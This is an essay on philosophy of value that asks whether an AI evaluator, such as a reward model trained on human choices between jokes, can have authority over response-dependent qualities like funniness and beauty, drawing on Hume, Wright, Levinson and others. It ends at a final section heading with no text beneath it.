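# Can an AI evaluator's verdict be authoritative where human responses set the standard?

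## How human responses can set a standard

AI systems now judge many things that people have usually judged by reacting to them. They score jokes and photographs, flag comments as offensive, and rank chatbots' answers. An *AI evaluator* is any AI system that scores, ranks or classifies things in this way. It is fairly clear how a machine could get the length of a plank right or wrong, since the plank has that length whether or not anybody looks at it. Funniness, beauty and offensiveness seem different. It is hard to see how a joke could be funny if nobody would ever find it so. Philosophers call such a standard *response-dependent*, meaning that whether something is funny, beautiful or offensive depends, at least in part, on how certain people would respond to it.

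If human responses set the standard, an AI evaluator may be able to do no more than forecast them. But people defer to critics and contest judges, and sometimes to forecasts, so its verdict might have some authority too. Whether it does depends on whose responses set the standard and on what "authority" means.

An old joke can serve as a test case. A man asks a librarian whether she has any books on paranoia. She whispers, "They're right behind you."

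You could find out whether people laugh at a joke by telling it to two hundred of them and counting. Philosophers disagree about whether the count would also show that the joke is funny, and most of their positions are different ways of filling in one formula.

### One formula, four readings

The formula is:

**x is C if and only if subjects S would respond R under conditions K.**

Here x is the thing being judged (the library joke) and C is the quality (being funny). "If and only if" means that the two sides are either both true or both false. The word "would" is there because a joke can be funny before anyone has heard it, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Philosophers call a standing tendency like fragility a disposition, and they call theories of this form dispositional theories.

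Two philosophers gave the idea its modern form in 1989. Mark Johnston coined the term "response-dependent" for concepts that depend on, or are interdependent with, concepts of our own responses in specified conditions, as Yates recounts in *Response-Dependence* (2008), a survey of the field. Johnston's stock example was colour. To be red is to be disposed to look red to standard perceivers under standard conditions, and anyone who has the concept can know this just by thinking about it. David Lewis, in *Dispositional theories of value* (2009), a paper that first appeared in 1989, applied the approach to value in general. He defined a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Lewis saw that this definition settles very little until we specify what attitude valuing is, what category of things can have value, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. These questions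 correspond roughly to the blanks R, x, K and S.

Specifying the response R takes some care, even for a joke. Laughter is the wrong candidate because people also laugh from anxiety, derision or embarrassment, and the philosopher Berys Gaut adds that nitrous oxide can make them laugh at nothing. Amusement is a better candidate. R could also be the *judgment* that the joke is funny, but then the word "funny" appears on both sides of the formula, which no longer explains funniness in other terms. Yates thinks this kind of circle is tolerable, because a person's judging something to be so is a psychological fact like any other. Still, amusement and the judgment don't always occur together, since a comedian who has told the library joke five hundred times may judge it funny and feel nothing.

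With R fixed as amusement, the simplest way to fill in the rest is to pick a group of people whose responses set the standard (the *reference group*) and take them as they are. On this *actual-response reading*, the library joke is funny if and only if most adults in Leeds, say, would find it amusing on an ordinary evening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* describes a similar theory, which it calls dispositionalism, with normal humans as the group and standard conditions as K. The actual-response reading is attractive because you can measure the answer.

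If most people's responses set the standard, the majority can never be wrong. Alex King, in *Response-Dependence and Aesthetic Theory*, thinks this is fine for some qualities and bad for others. It would be very surprising if a great many normal people, in normal conditions, were mistaken about which things are red or bitter, but not if they were mistaken about which things are beautiful. Immanuel Kant drew a similar line in the eighteenth century. He held that whether a wine is nice depends on individual preference, and that even a food expert only knows what will please a certain kind of palate. But someone who calls a thing beautiful claims everyone's agreement, and whether they are correct, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) explains Kant's view, does not depend on what most people like. Jokes could plausibly fall on either side of Kant's line, which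 is partly why they are a useful test.

A natural repair is to be more selective about S. People may not laugh at the library joke because they don't know what paranoia is, heard the joke yesterday, or can't stand the person telling it. On the *qualified-judge reading*, the joke is funny if and only if suitably skilled, informed and unbiased judges would find it amusing. In David Hume's famous version, the standard is the joint verdict of judges who have delicacy of taste, practice, experience in comparing works, freedom from prejudice, and good sense.

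King points out that this reading covers two different views, depending on which qualifications the judge needs. An experimenter can check some qualifications without knowing anything about what is funny, such as whether the listener speaks English, is sober, and hasn't heard the joke before. If the list contains only items like these, the qualified judge is a more carefully chosen member of the public, and the standard is still a fact about how some people would react. But "has a good sense of humour" already contains an evaluation. King thinks that Hume's list, on one reasonable interpretation, includes some evaluative items like this, and that a theory which relies on them is really a theory about which responses are fitting.

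That is the *merit reading*, which replaces the words "would respond" with a claim about what the object deserves. On this reading, the library joke is funny if and only if amusement is a fitting response to it, so it can be funny even if nobody laughs. Philosophers call such views fitting attitude theories. On these views, to call something funny is to endorse amusement at it, not to predict it. The drawback, as King notes, is that such a theory explains funniness by fittingness and then needs an account of fittingness. Part of the appeal of response-dependence was that it needed nothing mysterious, only people and their reactions, and the merit reading loses some of that appeal.

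The *relativist reading* instead shrinks the reference group to one. On this reading, a verdict is true or false only relative to a judge or a taste. In Kölbel's *The Judge-Dependence of Aesthetic and Moral Judgement* (2020), a person is correct to call something funny if and only if that person is disposed to be amused by it in favourable conditions. So if Ann is disposed to be amused by the library joke and Ben is not, Ann can correctly call it funny and Ben can correctly refuse to. Mag Uidhir and Oliveira, in *Aesthetic Higher-Order Evidence for Subjectivists*, work with a version on which Ann and Ben use the same English word to ascribe different properties, roughly funny-to-Ann and funny-to-Ben.

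People can still be wrong on this reading. Ann's claim is about her disposition, and one evening's laughter is only a sample of it. Perhaps she laughed because the whole room was laughing. Mag Uidhir and Oliveira imagine two friends, Jenny and Carlos, who eat out every week, share every dish, and always agree about it for much the same reasons. One week they eat the same chili separately, and Jenny finds it delicious while Carlos finds it terrible. Strictly, they are talking about different properties, but given their record of agreement, his reaction is some evidence that her enjoyment was a fluke. Even if funniness is relative to Ann, the verdict of a machine with a good record of predicting her taste would presumably be evidence about it too.

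In *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (2012), Egan asks what a dispositional theory should imply if "we" turn out not to respond alike. Much of relativism's appeal comes from this problem. It hardly arises for colour. Kölbel thinks colour concepts require competent judges in good conditions to agree, so a person who persistently calls grass red has bad eyesight or a poor grasp of the word. He thinks aesthetic concepts have no such requirement, because we don't usually treat a difference in taste as a sign of incompetence.

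The human responses that set a standard can also change over time. If everyone gets sick of library jokes over the next twenty years, has this one stopped being funny, or have people stopped being able to enjoy it? Yates discusses a parallel case in which surgeons swap everyone's experiences of red and green overnight. On the plain formula, grass becomes red the next morning, which strikes many people as the wrong description. The usual fix is to add "actual" to the formula, so that S means people constituted as they are now and the altered patients no longer count. Yates does not share the intuition about colour but is less sure about morals. Simon Blackburn's example is more persuasive there, since cruelty to animals would not become permissible just because everyone came to approve of it. For jokes, either reading seems defensible, but anyone who appeals to "what people find funny" has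 to choose one.

### Causing a response and meriting one

The merit reading can seem evasive because it denies both that people's reactions settle what is funny and that funniness is a hidden property, which leaves it unclear what "merit" refers to. Its defenders usually begin with cases where the difference between causing a response and meriting it is hard to deny.

John McDowell proposed that values, like colours, make sense only in relation to a sensibility such as ours. But where redness is a disposition to look red, a moral quality is a disposition to elicit *merited* responses, as Cuneo summarises the proposal in *Are Moral Qualities Response-dependent?* (2001). Danger illustrates the difference, because a danger merits fear whether or not it causes any. An odourless gas leak is dangerous even if it frightens nobody, and a harmless spider isn't, despite the fear it causes.

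Justin D'Arms, a philosopher of emotion, argues in Scarantino's interview *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science* (2016) that danger can't be defined by probable harm alone, without reference to fear. You can choke on a cherry, but eating cherries isn't dangerous, so danger must involve harm that is likely enough and bad enough. A rational alien without emotions would understand the harms and probabilities but would still wonder why we draw a line at one place on a smooth scale of risk. D'Arms thinks the line marks where fear becomes fitting. Two parents can agree on the exact odds of concussion from heading a football and still disagree about whether heading is dangerous for children, because they disagree about what to be afraid of.

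D'Arms treats the funny and the shameful alike. When people argue about whether it is shameful to back down from a fight, they are not arguing about how many people would feel ashamed. D'Arms describes a teenager who has become convinced that there is nothing wrong with being gay but still feels deeply ashamed of it, because his family and society condemn it. If "shameful" meant "tends to cause shame around here", the teenager's belief that being gay is not shameful would contradict plain evidence, including his own feelings. It obviously doesn't, so a survey can't settle whether he is right. The argument seems strong for shame but somewhat weaker for jokes, since many people readily retreat to "well, *I* found it funny", and it is hard to imagine the teenager's family saying something similar about shame.

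Anyone who accepts the merit reading has to say which reasons count. Suppose a friend has just come out of hospital after a frightening episode of paranoia, and someone tells the library joke at dinner. It would be unkind to laugh, and maybe even to be privately amused. D'Arms and his co-author Daniel Jacobson think it doesn't follow that the joke isn't funny, and they call that inference the *moralistic fallacy*. Their own example is a cutting joke at a friend's expense. A good friend should perhaps be angry rather than amused, but this has no bearing on whether the joke is any good. The same mistake can also make a joke seem better than it is. If your boss tells the library joke at a party, you have an excellent reason to be amused, but, as D'Arms tells Scarantino, you may realise later that the joke was pretty weak.

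Some people think morality can bear on whether a joke is funny. Moralism about humour, as Gaut sets it out, claims at a first pass that a joke isn't funny if it manifests ethically bad attitudes. More moderate critics of D'Arms and Jacobson distinguish the bad effects of laughing from a moral flaw in the joke itself, and hold that such a flaw can make the joke less funny, at least for some people. But this dispute is about which moral considerations bear on funniness, and it doesn't affect the dinner-table case, because the friend's illness isn't a flaw in the joke.

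Fitting attitude theorists still need to separate the reasons that bear on whether amusement is fitting from all the other reasons for or against being amused. They can't do this by saying "the ones that bear on whether it's funny", since funniness is what they set out to explain. D'Arms and Jacobson's book *Rational Sentimentalism* (2023) tries to build a theory of this kind, in which the shameful is whatever makes shame fitting, not whatever elicits it. Berker, in *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?* (2025), challenges their claim that nobody can state when fear, pride or amusement is fitting without mentioning the responses themselves. If Berker is right, some of these values may depend less on human responses than they appear to.

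### Wright's test for which side comes first

Accepting the formula for some group of judges means accepting that the joke's being funny and the judges' finding it funny go together. It leaves open which explains the other. In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and only those, but Euthyphro thinks the acts are pious because the gods love them, while Socrates thinks the gods love them because they are pious. The philosopher Crispin Wright devised a test for deciding between these two kinds of answer, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains in detail. Judgments *determine* the facts if Euthyphro's kind of answer is right, and *track* them if Socrates's is.

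Wright considers only people's best judgments, the ones they form in good conditions. For colour, this means an object in plain view, light like that outdoors on a cloudy summer noon, and an attentive observer with normal eyesight who understands the colour word. Wright puts these conditions at the front of his formula: *if* conditions are good, then the thing is red if and only if the observer judges it red. The simpler formula, that a thing is red if and only if it would look red in good conditions, fails for a red chameleon sitting on a green carpet in a dark room. Turning on the light to see it properly would make it go green, so it is red in the dark but would not look red in good conditions. Wright then asks whether his own conditional meets four requirements.

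1. Anyone who has the concept can know that the conditional is true just by reflecting on it, without doing experiments.
2. The conditions have real content. "Whatever it takes to get the colour right" would make the conditional true of anything.
3. The conditions don't assume facts about the very quality in question.
4. Nothing else explains why the conditional meets the other three requirements. A person who has the concept of pain is in pain if and only if she judges that she is, but this is because people are infallible about their own pains, and the judging does not create the pain.

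Red meets all four requirements, so Wright concludes that our best judgments help to determine what is red, but shape does not meet them all. To judge a shape well, you have to look from several positions, and the object must keep its shape as you move, which already assumes that it has one. Several observers looking at once could avoid this problem. A more serious problem is that we trust measurement over sight. We know only from experience whether careful looking agrees with careful measuring, so the conditional fails the first requirement, and visual judgments merely track shape.

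Wright also tried a moral example, the judgment that a remark of Jones's was culpably insensitive. The judge of such a remark must know the facts and pay attention, but must also be a morally suitable person. This last condition assumes some moral truths, and it comes close to guaranteeing the right answer. It therefore does not meet the second and third requirements, and the analogy with colour fails.

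The library joke seems to face the same difficulty as Jones's remark. Suppose the good conditions are that the listener is attentive and sober, understands the words, and hasn't heard the joke before. Reflecting on the concept apparently isn't enough to show that such a listener must be right about whether the joke is funny, since people who understand the word "funny" perfectly well accuse each other of having no sense of humour. Adding "and has a good sense of humour" seems to guarantee that the listener is right, but only because it presupposes the answer. A firm believer in the actual-response reading could consistently reply that accusing a whole attentive audience of error is just snobbery. Even so, nobody can simply assume that an audience makes jokes funny in the way that normal observers may make tomatoes red. Failing the test doesn't make funniness something like shape, either.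 Wright concluded that moral values fit neither model.

### Four standings a verdict can have

All of this bears on what people might mean when they ask whether a verdict has authority. This report separates four standings, and a verdict can have more than one of them. This is a working division, not a theory of authority.

A *predictive verdict* is only evidence of how some people respond or would respond. If a comedy club's software forecasts that seventy of a hundred people will enjoy the library joke, the club can check the forecast by telling the joke. A high forecast doesn't oblige anyone to accept that the joke is funny.

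A source has *expert authority* when others have reason to believe it over their own judgment, though it can be wrong. A veteran comedy writer might tell a beginner that the library joke works and that the beginner's improved version doesn't, and the beginner might do well to believe this before seeing why. What a source can be an expert about depends on the reading. If funniness is simply what a certain crowd enjoys, then a sufficiently good forecaster of that crowd is an expert on funniness, and there is little difference between predictive and expert standing. On the merit reading, the forecaster knows a lot about crowds but may know nothing about which jokes deserve their laughter. Sources that feel nothing raise a further worry. Johnston, writing later about beauty, charm and similar values, held that someone who has never been moved by them is ignorant of them. If this is right and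 extends to jokes, a system that is never amused could know that a joke is popular and still lack something that the comedy writer has.

A verdict has *finality* when it settles a matter under a rule or agreement, even if the verdict is mistaken. Suppose the club runs a contest and the rules give the decision to the host. If the host picks a worse joke over the library joke, the worse joke wins. People may be right to complain that the decision was bad, but the winner keeps the prize. Finality is easy to create because the participants only have to accept a procedure, and they can give it to a machine's verdict as easily as to a coin toss.

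A judge has *constitutive authority* when their own response helps to make the verdict correct. Euthyphro thought the gods had it. On the actual-response reading, the adults of Leeds have it collectively, but none of them has it individually. On the relativist reading, each person has it, but only about what is funny to them, and they can still be wrong, as Jenny may have been about the chili. Qualified judges have it only if their best judgments determine the facts. If those judgments merely track the facts, the judges are only experts. On the merit reading, nobody has it, because a joke can deserve amusement it never gets.

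An AI evaluator would have constitutive authority only if it belonged to the reference group, meaning that its own output was one of the responses the formula counts. No amount of accuracy in predicting the existing group's responses would establish that it belongs to the group.

### What a reward model learns

These distinctions apply to a common kind of AI evaluator called a *reward model*. It is trained on human choices to give scores, which developers then use to train another model or select among its outputs. To build one for jokes, a developer shows human raters pairs of jokes, and the raters pick the one they think is better in each pair. Picking is easier than giving marks out of ten, since people use marks very differently. The reward model is a neural network that takes in a joke and puts out a single number, r. Training adjusts the network, pair after pair, so that the joke the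 rater chose tends to get a higher number than the other.

To make "tends to" exact, developers usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

**P(A chosen over B) = 1/(1+exp(-(rA-rB)))**

Here exp is the exponential function, rA is the score of joke A and rB is the score of joke B. If the scores are equal, the formula gives 1/(1+1), or 50%. As A's score rises further above B's, the probability approaches 100% but never reaches it.

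Suppose A is the library joke, B is some other joke, and 70 raters out of 100 choose A. What gap should the model settle on? Each time a rater chooses A, training pushes the gap up, and it pushes harder the less likely the model thought that choice was. Each choice of B pushes the gap down in the same way. If p is the model's current probability for A, the upward pushes add up to 70 × (1 − p) and the downward ones to 30 × p. They balance when p is 0.7. Putting 0.7 into the formula and solving for the gap gives

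rA − rB = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

So a gap of about 0.85 encodes the prediction that 70% of choices will go to A. For 90% the gap would be about 2.2. (In practice a network scores a huge number of jokes at once and sees most pairs only once, so it estimates these frequencies from similar cases, but the target is the same.)

Only the differences between scores have meaning here. Adding ten to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so a score of 3 alone doesn't show that a joke is funny, or even that anyone would smile at it. Even in a set of terrible jokes, one could score highest. The formula also assumes that everything lies on one scale. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the differences add up to about 1.7, so the model must predict that A will beat C about 84% of the time, even if real raters would choose A more or less often than that.

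The score also doesn't show where the 70% came from. Every rater might slightly prefer the library joke and pick it seven times in ten, or seven raters in ten might love it while the other three can't stand it. Without information about who made which choice, both cases produce the same gap of 0.85. They are very different for a relativist, because the second involves two tastes, and the joke is funny relative to only one of them.

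In the original formula, S is the raters, K is the conditions they work in, and R is choosing one joke over another. R is neither laughter nor amusement, since a tired rater may well choose without feeling anything. The score predicts how often raters would choose a joke, so it is in the first instance a predictive verdict. If the raters are also the right reference group and the actual-response reading is correct, a good prediction of their choices is good evidence about what is funny. On the merit reading, the developer might try telling the raters to ignore their own reactions and pick the joke that *deserves* the bigger laugh. That would be a different question, and perhaps a better one, but the model would still learn how often people give each answer.

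## Hume's wine tasters and the idea of a machine critic

A reward model learns from whichever raters the developer hires. Hume would have considered most of them unqualified to judge art. In his version of the qualified-judge reading, *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), very few people can judge a work of art well, and the standard is the joint verdict of those few, whom he called true judges. If Hume is right, a machine that predicts the average rater's response is not a critic, but perhaps a better machine could be one.

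Hume uses a story from *Don Quixote* to explain what good taste is. Two relatives of Sancho Panza give their opinions of a cask of wine with an excellent reputation. One thinks it over and pronounces the wine good, apart from a slight taste of leather. The other also likes it but notices a taste of iron. Everybody laughs at them. Then someone empties the cask and finds an old key at the bottom, tied to a leather thong.

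### What the key proves

Finding the key proved that the two men could taste things nobody else noticed. The key is good evidence because people can see it without being good judges of wine. It also shows that neither man was perfect, since one missed the iron and the other missed the leather. That is a decent reason to want a *joint* verdict.

The key doesn't prove that the taste of leather and iron made the wine worse. Both tasters thought it did, but a drinker who likes a metallic tang could conclude from the same key that it had improved the wine. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, points out that nothing in the story links the taste of leather and iron to the quality of the wine. He thinks Hume fills the gap with "rules of art", which are generalisations about what has pleased people in many countries and ages. One of Hume's examples is that a painted figure should look balanced, because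 a figure that seems about to topple makes us think of falls and pain.

With such a rule, you can argue with a bad critic. You show him clear cases where he feels the force of the rule himself, then show him that the same quality is present, in a smaller amount, in the work you disagree about. If he accepts this but felt nothing when he looked at the work, he has to admit that the fault is his.

A chemical sensor could detect both the iron and the leather that Hume's tasters noticed in the wine, but we wouldn't call it a wine critic, because a critic must also respond in the right way to what it detects.

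### An AI evaluator and the five marks

Windsor notes that the five marks of Hume's true judge differ in kind. Only delicacy belongs to taste itself. Practice and comparison improve it, while good sense and freedom from prejudice are general virtues that a person of taste also needs. An AI evaluator could therefore do well on the other four marks and still lack delicacy, the most important one.

*Delicacy* is the ability to perceive every ingredient in a composition, however faint or mixed with others. Windsor argues that delicacy in Hume's sense has two steps, noticing a quality and then feeling pleasure or displeasure at it. You could test software for something like the first step by spoiling the metre in one line of a sonnet and seeing whether the score drops. But this only checks that the score moves in the right direction, and a program could pass by applying a rule about metre, without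 feeling anything.

Hume thinks a judge needs *practice* because first impressions are confused. The judge should see many works of a kind and go over an important work more than once. AI models have been exposed to more pictures and books than any person could be in a lifetime. But practice makes the feeling of Hume's judge more exact, whereas training improves a reward model's forecast of what raters will choose. If the raters were careless, more training makes the model better at predicting their careless choices.

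Reward models learn from pairs, but the *comparison* Hume requires of a critic is broader and depends on having experienced works of very different quality. He says that the coarsest painting has some lustre, and that a person who has seen nothing better will admire it. A model trained only on greeting-card verse could rank greeting cards perfectly and still be unable to rank them below Keats. A general-purpose language model has a much wider range, and plausibly surpasses any human critic in this respect.

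Software starts with an advantage over many reviewers in *freedom from prejudice*, because it has no friends or rivals among the novelists. But Hume also says that nothing except the object itself should influence the judge, and AI models can fail to meet that requirement. *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (Arita, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of GalleryGPT, an art-analysis system, found that models tend to recognise famous paintings and then write from memorised text instead of from the picture.

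An unprejudiced judge must also adopt the point of view of the audience the artist made the work for. Arita and colleagues gave 41 language models small puzzles about what artists, critics and viewers would think of each other. In one, a critic who secretly knows that a painting was copied praises it as original, and the model has to say how the artist would feel on reading the review. Performance varied a lot between models and tasks, and the team concedes that such questions may not have a single right answer.

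*Good sense* means seeing how the parts of a work fit together and whether the work achieves its purpose. It is probably the easiest mark for current language models to meet, since they can follow a long plot and find holes in it. Someone without taste can also check whether a critic has good sense.

Arita and colleagues also compared a machine critic with human experts. They gave a customised version of OpenAI's GPT-4o a summary of the philosopher Noël Carroll's theory of criticism, which holds that the critic's main job is to evaluate, along with short accounts of fifteen other approaches. In October 2024, visitors to a science festival in Japan read pairs of critiques of five paintings, one by the model and one by a human, and guessed which was the human's. Across 60 valid responses, the guesses were right 51.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

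One unusual pair matched the model's one-line comment on Goya's portrait of the Spanish royal family with a famous human one, often attributed to Théophile Gautier, that likened the picture to a portrait of a grocer who has just won the lottery. Most readers took the human joke for a machine's mistake, and they were more confident than the readers who answered correctly. Without this pair, accuracy rises to 56.3%.

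The team didn't ask the readers whether the critiques' verdicts were correct. It also threw out machine critiques that contained obvious factual errors and dropped a painting if the model failed three times, so the experiment can't show how accurately the model sees. The human texts came from Smarthistory, an art-education site, but another copy of GPT-4o had cut them to three paragraphs and removed whatever a viewer couldn't infer from the image, such as the artist's name and the historical background. The readers were therefore comparing machine prose with machine-edited prose that had lost much of the experts' knowledge.

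The experiment does support the claim that a carefully prompted model from 2024 could write plausible criticism. In about a quarter of the responses, the reader even preferred the critique they had taken for the machine's. Plausible criticism can be useful even when the verdict behind it isn't trustworthy. Hume remarks that many people who would miss a fine stroke on their own can enjoy it once somebody points it out. They can check for it in the painting whether a person or a machine wrote the critique.

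### Does a judge have to feel anything?

Even if an AI evaluator had all five marks, as far as perception and reasoning go, it would still differ from Hume's judge, who is pleased or displeased by what he sees. Hume thinks beauty belongs to the sentiment that objects produce, not to the objects themselves. The joint verdict of the true judges therefore consists of feelings. On this view, a system that feels nothing apparently can't contribute to that verdict and can at most predict it.

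Hume's remarks on the Italian poet Ariosto support this position. Hume thinks that Ariosto pleases us in spite of his incoherent stories and strange mixture of styles. But he adds that if these supposed faults turned out to be what pleases us, they could not be faults, however surprising the pleasure. Feeling can therefore overrule any rule of criticism, and a trained model resembles a huge set of such rules because it generalises from past responses. If the model gives a new kind of novel a low score and the true judges all love the novel, the model is wrong. Nobody could defend the score by showing that all the true judges, in good conditions, had the wrong feelings.

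The opposing position is that only reliable calibration to the judges matters. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste*, an essay on a personal blog, defends the underlying idea that we want a standard of taste so that we can predict which works will give us the most aesthetic pleasure. If prediction is the purpose, the best predictor is the best guide, whether or not it enjoys anything.

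The philosopher Peter Railton compares Hume's judges to clocks, which can also help this side. We use clocks to tell the time, but a clock doesn't make it noon. If the judges similarly just register which objects are naturally fitted to please human beings, their feelings are the mechanism they use to do so. Another mechanism might do the same job, just as a quartz watch can replace a pendulum clock.

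Much of this disagreement goes away once you separate expert authority from constitutive authority. Imagine ten true judges and a model with an excellent record of predicting them. Nine of them love a film. The tenth sees it with a heavy cold and hates it, although the model forecast that she would like it. She has good reason to distrust her reaction and watch the film again. So the model can have expert authority over any one judge, even though it feels nothing. But if the judges' joint verdict makes the film good, the model can't have authority over all ten, because there is nothing for it to be right about except what they will feel. If their verdict only indicates that the film is good, as a clock indicates the time, the model could in principle have authority over all of them.

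A good record also has a practical limit, since it is evidence only about works that resemble those in it. People often want a critic for works unlike any in the record. A human judge can look at such a work and react, while the model has to extrapolate.

### An AI that enjoyed paintings

If some future AI did feel pleasure at paintings, it isn't obvious that its pleasure would count. Hume bases the standard on the common makeup of human beings, which an AI wouldn't automatically share, and says that the principles of taste are nearly the same in everyone. But he doesn't mention being human in any of the five marks.

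Adding the AI to the reference group could change a verdict only if its pleasures sometimes differed from those of the best human judges. Hume attributes some differences to a defect, as when a man with a fever can't taste his food properly, but he thinks others are blameless. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can show that one of these preferences is right. An AI with a different inner constitution seems closer to the blameless kind of case. We would have no more reason to adopt its taste than a twenty-year-old has to adopt a fifty-year-old's.

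An AI that was more sensitive than people would be a harder case. Supertasters, who have more taste buds than usual, find certain foods bitter that other people enjoy. An AI might similarly dislike a recording because of a faint hum that no human could hear. An engineer with the right equipment could confirm the hum, much as emptying the cask revealed the key. But the recording would be no worse for human listeners, because a sound they can't hear can't displease them. If the AI instead noticed a flaw that people could hear once they knew about it, it would have detected a real fault by the human standard, but people's displeasure, not the AI's, would make it a fault.

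The reference group could also be the audience the work is meant for. In *New Prospects for Aesthetic Hedonism*, Matthen holds that a work's aesthetic value derives from the responses it elicits from its intended audience, and that this value can vary with the audience's culture. Chopin wrote for human listeners, so an AI's enjoyment would presumably add nothing to the value of a nocturne. But if somebody composed music for AI systems that could enjoy it, those systems would be the reference group for that music, and human critics would be forecasting the systems' responses.

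### How to find the true judges

To calibrate a machine to the true judges, you first have to find them. Hume calls the question of where to find such critics embarrassing. In Peter Kivy's now-standard statement of the problem, which Windsor quotes, good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five marks, and critics with the five marks are those who approve good works. A developer who wants expert raters can easily reason in the same circle, because the obvious way to test their taste is to see whether they like good things.

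Kivy thought he could break most of the circle. You can recognise good sense and freedom from prejudice without knowing which works are good, and he suggested that delicacy of taste usually comes with general emotional sensitivity. That would leave only practice and comparison inside the circle. Windsor doubts the claim about sensitivity. Hume advised people who feel life's troubles too keenly to cultivate a taste for art as a remedy, and he probably wouldn't have if he thought they already had it.

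Jeffrey Wieand replied that the circle affects only our knowledge, and that the verdicts of true judges could make things beautiful even if we couldn't tell who the judges were. This may be correct, but it doesn't help anyone who has to choose a judge. James Noxon accepted the circle as a historical fact, since works survive because connoisseurs look after them, and connoisseurs earn their reputation by appreciating such works. Windsor agrees about the history but objects that it gives no reason to think the connoisseurs' taste is better.

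Windsor's own reply seems the most promising. We can identify some good works by their long and general approval, without help from the true judges. Homer, for example, pleased audiences in Athens and Rome, and two thousand years later he still pleased people in Paris and London. We can draw rules of art from such works and then use the rules to test people's delicacy. In Windsor's example, two visitors to the National Gallery argue about Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*. One points out that a disciple's receding hand is much too large, and the other admits to having missed it. If this happens often enough in one afternoon, it is reasonable to think the first visitor has the finer taste.

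The test of time is slow and can miss good work for centuries. Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century, and critics rediscovered him only in the early twentieth.

It has a further weakness as a test for a language model, whose training text already contains the results. If a model ranks Homer above a forgotten poet, it may only be repeating his reputation. Arita and colleagues tried to guard against a similar problem by leaving out paintings that their model could identify. Obscure or new works would make a fairer test, but there is not yet a lasting judgment of them to compare with the model's. It may be better to test whether the model can find particular flaws, like the hand, in works that were not in its training data.

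### Why care what ideal critics enjoy?

Even if we could find the true judges, other people might not care what they like. In 2002 Jerrold Levinson called this the "real problem" with Hume's standard. He imagined "izeal" critics, who have some other set of traits in place of Hume's. If they were all left-handed and fond of brass bands, for example, they would enjoy different works from Hume's ideal critics, and nobody thinks the rest of us should try to enjoy those works too. So a person who is happy with her own taste can reasonably ask why Hume's critics deserve more attention than izeal ones.

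Levinson's answer starts from masterpieces, works that people have admired widely in the culture that produced them, in other cultures, and over long periods. He thinks the best explanation for this admiration is that the works have an unusual power to satisfy human beings, though fashion and imitation could explain some of it. Ideal critics are the people who can appreciate masterpieces, so they are well placed to notice the same power in works that haven't had time to become famous. We have reason to care what these critics enjoy because they can lead us to better experiences than the ones we have now.

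This answer doesn't require the guide to enjoy anything. An AI that kept recommending books that people found hard at first and later loved would give them the same reason to listen. Human critics have one advantage at the start, since a critic's own pleasure shows that at least one person can enjoy the book. The AI would first have to build its record with human readers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) describes an objection to the idea that pleasure is what we want from art, and gives the example of a reader who overrates *The Da Vinci Code* and underrates *Middlemarch*. On Levinson's view, she should give *Middlemarch* another try because she is missing out on pleasure. It is much harder to explain why she should stop overrating *The Da Vinci Code*, since she would then enjoy it less. Most of us still think she has some reason to see the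 book as it is, which suggests that we want more from art than the greatest possible pleasure.

### If the value comes before the response

Michael Watkins and James Shelley reject response-dependence about aesthetic value altogether. Their 2012 paper begins with a chameleon much like the one that poses a problem for the simple formula about red, then turns to art. They imagine that an angel prevents anyone from ever seeing one of Picasso's masterpieces, or that Leonardo used a yellow paint that kills people just before they see the picture. No judge could see these paintings, so none would be pleased by them. If the paintings are still good, their value can't consist in how judges would respond.

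A defender of Hume can answer that a glass in thick packaging is still fragile, even though it won't break if you hit it. Likewise, the angel hides the painting's power to please without removing it. The good conditions in the formula should also exclude angels and lethal paint. Alternatively, the defender could accept the conclusion about the Leonardo and say that a picture nobody can survive seeing isn't a great work of visual art. Either answer seems respectable, so the examples probably don't refute response-dependence on their own.

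A more troubling question is whether a novel is good because careful, well-informed readers enjoy it, or whether they enjoy it because it is good. If such readers enjoy *Middlemarch* more than *The Da Vinci Code*, the natural explanation is that they notice its better prose, deeper characters and greater insight. That sounds like saying that they enjoy it more *because* it is better. Socrates held that the gods love the pious because it is pious, and Watkins and Shelley take the same side about art. A follower of Hume can reply that good prose and deep characters are just the features that cause the pleasure. Hume's critics then ask how someone could fully experience everything that makes the novel good without experiencing its goodness.

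Watkins and Shelley themselves hold that a thing has aesthetic value if it merits an experience of it as meriting that very experience. The account is deliberately circular, because they think aesthetic value is basic and can't be defined in simpler terms. It resembles the merit reading but doesn't try to reduce aesthetic value to the fitting response. King mentions a similar worry about fitting attitude theories, since it seems more natural to say that appreciation is fitting because a thing is beautiful than the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, in its August 2026 revision, calls the arguments on Watkins and Shelley's side far from decisive, but adds that their opponents have mostly not yet replied.

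If Watkins and Shelley are right, no group of judges has constitutive authority over beauty, so it doesn't matter whether an AI could belong to the reference group. AI expertise would be skill at detecting something already there, like a radiologist's skill at finding fractures. An AI could even be right when every human judge was wrong, which would be impossible if the judges' joint verdict were what makes a work good.

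Such an AI would be difficult to build, though, and it would be even harder to know that you had succeeded. Developers would still have to train it mostly on human verdicts, which on this view are only fallible evidence. With enough verdicts, a model could average out the mistakes of individual critics, but it would learn the mistakes they all share. Watkins and Shelley also tie aesthetic value closely to experience. An AI without experiences might be like a colour-blind person with a spectrometer, who can correctly say that a tomato is red but doesn't see the red. We trust the spectrometer because we can check it against other instruments and against people with normal sight. Suppose the AI announced that some forgotten novel was better than *Middlemarch*, and the best readers still disagreed after several careful readings. Watkins and Shelley would have to allow that the AI might be right,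 but it is hard to see why anyone should believe it unless it could point to something in the novel that those readers had missed.

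## Accepting a verdict on a painting you have not seen

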